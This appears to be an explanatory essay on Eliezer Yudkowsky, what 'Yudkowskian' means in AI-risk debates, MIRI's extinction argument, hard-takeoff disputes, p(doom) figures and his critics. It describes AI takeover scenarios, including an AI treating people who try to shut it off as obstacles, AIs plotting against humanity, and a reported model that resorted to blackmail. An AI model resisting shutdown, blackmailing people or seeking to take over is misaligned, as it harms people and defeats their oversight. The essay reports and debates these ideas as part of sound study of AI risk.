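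*Please Be Serious* also gives weak support for its claim that "major news outlets" have focused on Yudkowsky's fashion sense. Its footnote cites a single article, which Yudkowsky had called a "smear article". The article included a picture of him in a sparkly hat, and the paper's author hadn't read it in full because of a paywall. When *Please Be Serious* also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader disliked the tone but agreed that Yudkowsky needed to work on his appearances, citing an interview with Ezra Klein in which he had seemed unprepared and defensive. This repeated the complaint of 2023, which was about how he came across in interviews rather than what he wore.

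Yudkowsky's answer, quoted in the post, is that if it ever starts to look like "the difference between death and life", he may change, "or more likely simply withdraw from public view". The author takes this to mean that humanity is doomed anyway, so his reputation hardly matters. But it could equally mean that the clothes make too little difference to bother about. What he did in 2025 fits the second reading better, because he changed his hat for the book tour, when he thought a great deal depended on how strangers saw him, and went back to dressing up for a paid shouting match. His answer doesn't address the case that worries his critic, in which the costume does a little harm each time and would be easy to leave at home.

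## What does "Yudkowskian" mean, and what does the label do in arguments over AI risk?

"Yudkowskian" sounds more respectable than "Big Yud" and has two meanings. The broader one covers anything typical of Yudkowsky's thought, including ideas unrelated to AI killing people. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile New Statesman essay, Watkins (2025) uses "key Yudkowskian concept" for the idea that a digital copy of your brain would be you, so that you could live forever in the cloud.

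On LessWrong, "Yudkowskian" usually refers to a position on AI risk. Between June 2022 and June 2023, a commenter gave reasons for disagreeing with "the Yudkowskian view of future AI", and most of them were about speed. The commenter thought people had outdone chimpanzees more by accumulating knowledge and cooperating than through raw intelligence, so an AI slightly smarter than a person couldn't take over the world alone. Others on the site write of "Yudkowskian foom", also called a hard takeoff, which is a jump within days or months from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans. A LessWrong reader who rejects the "Yudkowskian" view may be rejecting only that jump, while an outsider would probably think the word refers to the belief that AI will kill everyone.

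### The claims and how they connect

The full position is that AI will go well past human level, training will give it the wrong goals, and nobody will get a second try. On this view, extinction is therefore nearly certain, and everyone has to stop advancing AI. MIRI's *The Problem* explains the reasoning most clearly. The institute posted it on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August.

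MIRI's argument starts with the claim that AI won't stop at human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. AI might also improve its own design and then use those improvements to make more.

The next step in the argument is that long, difficult tasks take persistence. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win. An AI that pursued a real-world goal this way would treat anyone trying to switch it off as an obstacle, even if it didn't hate them.

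MIRI doesn't expect an AI's aim to be the one its developers wanted. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting it until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't determine its goals by inspecting the result. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to love junk food because sweet and fatty tastes used to be a good guide to nutrition. MIRI thinks an AI would similarly learn to pursue something that merely coincided with good behaviour during training.

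Engineers normally fix such problems by trial and error. MIRI answers that many of the problems won't appear until an AI is strong enough to win a conflict with humanity, when there would be no second try. As a minimum picture of such an AI, it asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking ten thousand times faster than people, which comes to about two hundred years of work a week. Such an AI would have uses for the matter and energy that people live on. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They want a worldwide halt, and think that learning to build such a system safely could take several generations of researchers.

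People can accept some of this without the rest. One reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Book Review*, would put "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds the case intriguing but thinks it leaves open how hard it is to get an AI's goals right, whether a hostile AI would win, and what people would do before such an AI existed.

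The near-certainty is the hardest part to support. If an argument has five steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only 59% likely. For the conclusion to be 99.5% likely, each step has to be about 99.9% likely. MIRI would object that its argument isn't a single chain of steps, since most of the goals an AI could have would be fatal to us, just as most lottery tickets lose. But that comparison assumes that training selects goals more or less at random, which the optimists deny.

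### Does the argument need a hard takeoff?

In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of the book for Asterisk, Clara Collier called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows" and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares barely mention it. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book was written not to depend on one. The book's central story is about an AI named Sable that can't improve itself much until humanity has already lost control. Collier then conceded that her wording was "not accurate", but she still thinks the story makes sense only with a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and the systems before it.

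Kraus has the same difficulty. The book draws a line between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to be a point of no return, and Kraus can't see why there would be such a clean break between them.

Yudkowsky answers with an analogy about someone raising a dragon in a city. However slowly the dragon grows, it will one day be able to burn the city down, and everything its owner learned while it was small and safe will have to work on the big dragon the first time. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* discusses this answer along with several reviewers' doubts.

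He said this to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who agreed that no plan removes all the risk but didn't think it followed that the plan would probably fail. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. Shlegeris thinks much depends on whether AIs start plotting before or after they are able to win. If they start long before, researchers can catch them and test remedies. If they start long after, people can use very capable AIs to work on the problem before the plotting begins.

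Paul Christiano, a researcher who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI risk for years, thinks Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Christiano agrees that alignment methods have to work on the first critical try, but he disagrees that nobody can learn anything useful before then.

This seems right and mostly settles the question. Neither the book nor *The Problem* needs a hard takeoff to show that there will be a first time when failure is fatal. To show that people will almost certainly fail, they need either a hard takeoff or another reason why lessons from weaker AIs wouldn't carry over. *The Problem* relies on speed more than the book does, since it says researchers would have "little time to iterate".

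### Who is how worried, and how fast do they think it will go?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Yudkowsky's is close to 100%. Roose's profile in DT Next begins with Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Yudkowsky has since lost patience with such figures, telling Roose to "stop making up these numbers" and comparing people who trade probabilities of doom to people who trade star signs.

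He also holds an extreme view of how fast AI will take off. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said he expected the economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until everybody fell over dead within seconds.

Christiano is known for predicting a "slow" takeoff, which he defined in 2018 as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this would be far faster than any growth in history. In 2022 he thought AI would go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition in years, possibly only months, rather than decades. In April 2023 he gave two estimates that could each be reported as his p(doom): a 22% chance of AI taking over, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future, by whatever route, within ten years of building powerful AI.

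Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on AI takeoff in 2008, on the blog they shared. Hanson argued that AI projects would keep borrowing each other's improvements, so no single one would get far ahead of the rest of the world. He still expects rapid change. In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an economy run by copies of human minds, the economy doubles every month or so. He is far less worried than Yudkowsky about one AI taking over the world, but his objection to that scenario doesn't translate neatly into a percentage estimate of AI risk.

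Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has given several estimates of the risk. MIRI quotes him as saying that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years at 10%. It also quotes him as saying in April 2024, "I actually think the risk is more than 50%". The writer Andrew Doyle reports another estimate, of 10% to 20% within thirty years. The lower figures may be what Hinton thinks he can responsibly tell other people. None of these estimates shows how fast he expects takeoff to be, meaning how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. Human-level AI could take thirty years to arrive and then far surpass people within a week.

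Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is a harder case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he asked for laws letting the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait makes most sense if AI could dangerously speed up its own development, which is the main idea behind a hard takeoff.

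But Amodei opposes a general pause, and a wait of two or three months is far shorter than MIRI's several generations. "Yudkowskian" doesn't fit him, unless it means only that he takes the danger seriously and wants the law to slow AI development. Yudkowsky wouldn't call him one either. Yudkowsky, who wants every AI company shut down, told Roose that some of Anthropic's employees were "noticeably better than the pack", but that this made no difference and the law should treat all the companies alike.

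### Answering the field by answering one man

Among people who know the arguments, "Yudkowskian" is a useful shorthand. It also lets someone admit to being worried about AI without sounding like Yudkowsky. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a period when its author came to prefer a "more measured, moderate approach" concerned with unemployment and surveillance, and became "increasingly unimpressed by the OG Yudkowsky/MIRI worldview". As the title suggests, the author has since come to feel the risk more strongly.

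Opponents use Yudkowsky's name differently, as a stand-in for the AI safety community. In "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", their November 2025 reply to critics of Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They write that the community does have "a central figure", so they reply to his book.

Barnett and colleagues first complain that the chapter on why AI would have alien goals contains practically no research on real AI systems, though it has a fictional dialogue of about 800 words and more than 1,400 words about an invented company. An online appendix does list real cases, including a model that resorted to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that Hitler was a person, and that these are horribly *human* ways to behave.

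They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could shape the brain only through the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like raising a child. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too.

Then they attack the idea that we get only one try. Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and they expect AI to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can notice problems and fix them. They also point out that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

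S.K., a LessWrong user who went through the essay point by point, thought that human-like drives would not be very reassuring, because so many Germans came to support the Nazis. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly thought that one superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous enough, and wished the essay had strengthened the argument before refuting it. Another reader replied that so many people in that community believe the argument in its current form that somebody has to answer it.

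The title's charge of unfalsifiability is only half fair. Barnett and colleagues write that Yudkowsky's theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. A theory that makes a prediction can be wrong, so it isn't unfalsifiable. Their better point is that its defenders always have an explanation ready. S.K., for example, argues that no existing AI could survive on its own, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying to kill everyone. That is reasonable, but it means good behaviour from weak AIs is hardly evidence against the theory, while S.K. still counts their bad behaviour as evidence for it.

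The essay is a serious reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, and it was fair to name them, but it does much less to answer the company's other critics. Someone can accept everything in it about gradual progress and still think the risk is high. Christiano already expected gradual progress when he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. A critic of *The Problem* on LessWrong, who thought MIRI had badly neglected the years in which people would work alongside human-level AI, still put it at about 35%. A company whose work carried even half that risk would need a strong justification for doing it.

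*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* also has his name in its title, but as part of the title of the Bankless interview it responds to. Its author, an alignment researcher who puts the chance of doom at around 5%, answers Yudkowsky's claims one at a time, in the order he made them. The author cites Hanson's observation that small groups with strange beliefs develop a private language that outsiders don't bother to learn, so outsiders attack the general plausibility of the belief and never reach the details.

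### Pinker, Alexander and the "doomers"

The broader label "doomer" causes similar trouble. In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI, and they ended up exchanging open letters. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Pinker's objection that scenarios of AI catastrophe treat intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans up to an all-knowing AI. The quotation opens with the words "Doomer scenarios have" in square brackets, so Alexander seems to have supplied the label for his own side.

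Alexander's reply doesn't depend on anything specific to Yudkowsky. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be even more intelligent, and that at some point AI will pass humans. He says his argument needs "nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this".

In the subtitle of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) promises to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". He opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker notes that Alexander puts the chance of AI extinguishing humanity between one in five and one in three, which he says is higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

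Alexander's one-in-three odds are alarming, but they mean he thinks humanity will probably survive. He gave them in a post about why he is *not* as much of a doomer as some people. Watkins calls him Yudkowsky's "disciple", yet Alexander wrote in his review of the 2025 book that its authors seemed to imagine an AI going "from zero to scary too fast for anyone to notice". He said he had argued with them about this before and still didn't really understand why they thought so. If "doomer" covers both men, refuting a hard takeoff won't answer every doomer's argument.

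### When his record matters

Yudkowsky's critics often bring up his old predictions. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) cites his claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel used that forecast, among others, to argue on the Effective Altruism Forum that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other established researchers. "Death With Dignity" had prompted him to write. It contained hardly any new arguments, so he took the strong reaction as a sign that people were deferring to Yudkowsky. Some readers thought it unfair to cite the nanotechnology prediction because Yudkowsky was very young when he made it. Garfinkel answered that few young people decide that a new technology is about to kill everyone and then devote years of their lives to stopping it, and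 that the prediction is strikingly similar to the one Yudkowsky makes now.

Garfinkel admitted he had picked his examples selectively, and later said he should have either defended his overall conclusion properly or dropped it. The strongest reply came from another researcher, who argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with spotless records have mostly avoided bold claims. On this view, readers should defer to Yudkowsky about which ideas deserve attention, even if he is overconfident about the odds.

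Garfinkel didn't dispute that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but thought this was a separate question from whether to trust his probabilities. He imagined Yudkowsky writing everything he has written but publishing none of it, until a freak magnetic storm put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but his estimates would be just as reliable as they are now.

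Yudkowsky's record of predictions can't show whether an argument is valid. If MIRI is wrong about what training does to an AI's goals, it would be just as wrong if he had never mentioned nanotechnology. But hardly anyone can check every step of the argument, and a reader who believes in a 99.5% chance of extinction because Yudkowsky said so is relying on his judgement. That reader should know what he said about nanotechnology and 2010, which is a reason to trust the number less, though as The Guardian also says, a "serial doom-monger" can "still be right".
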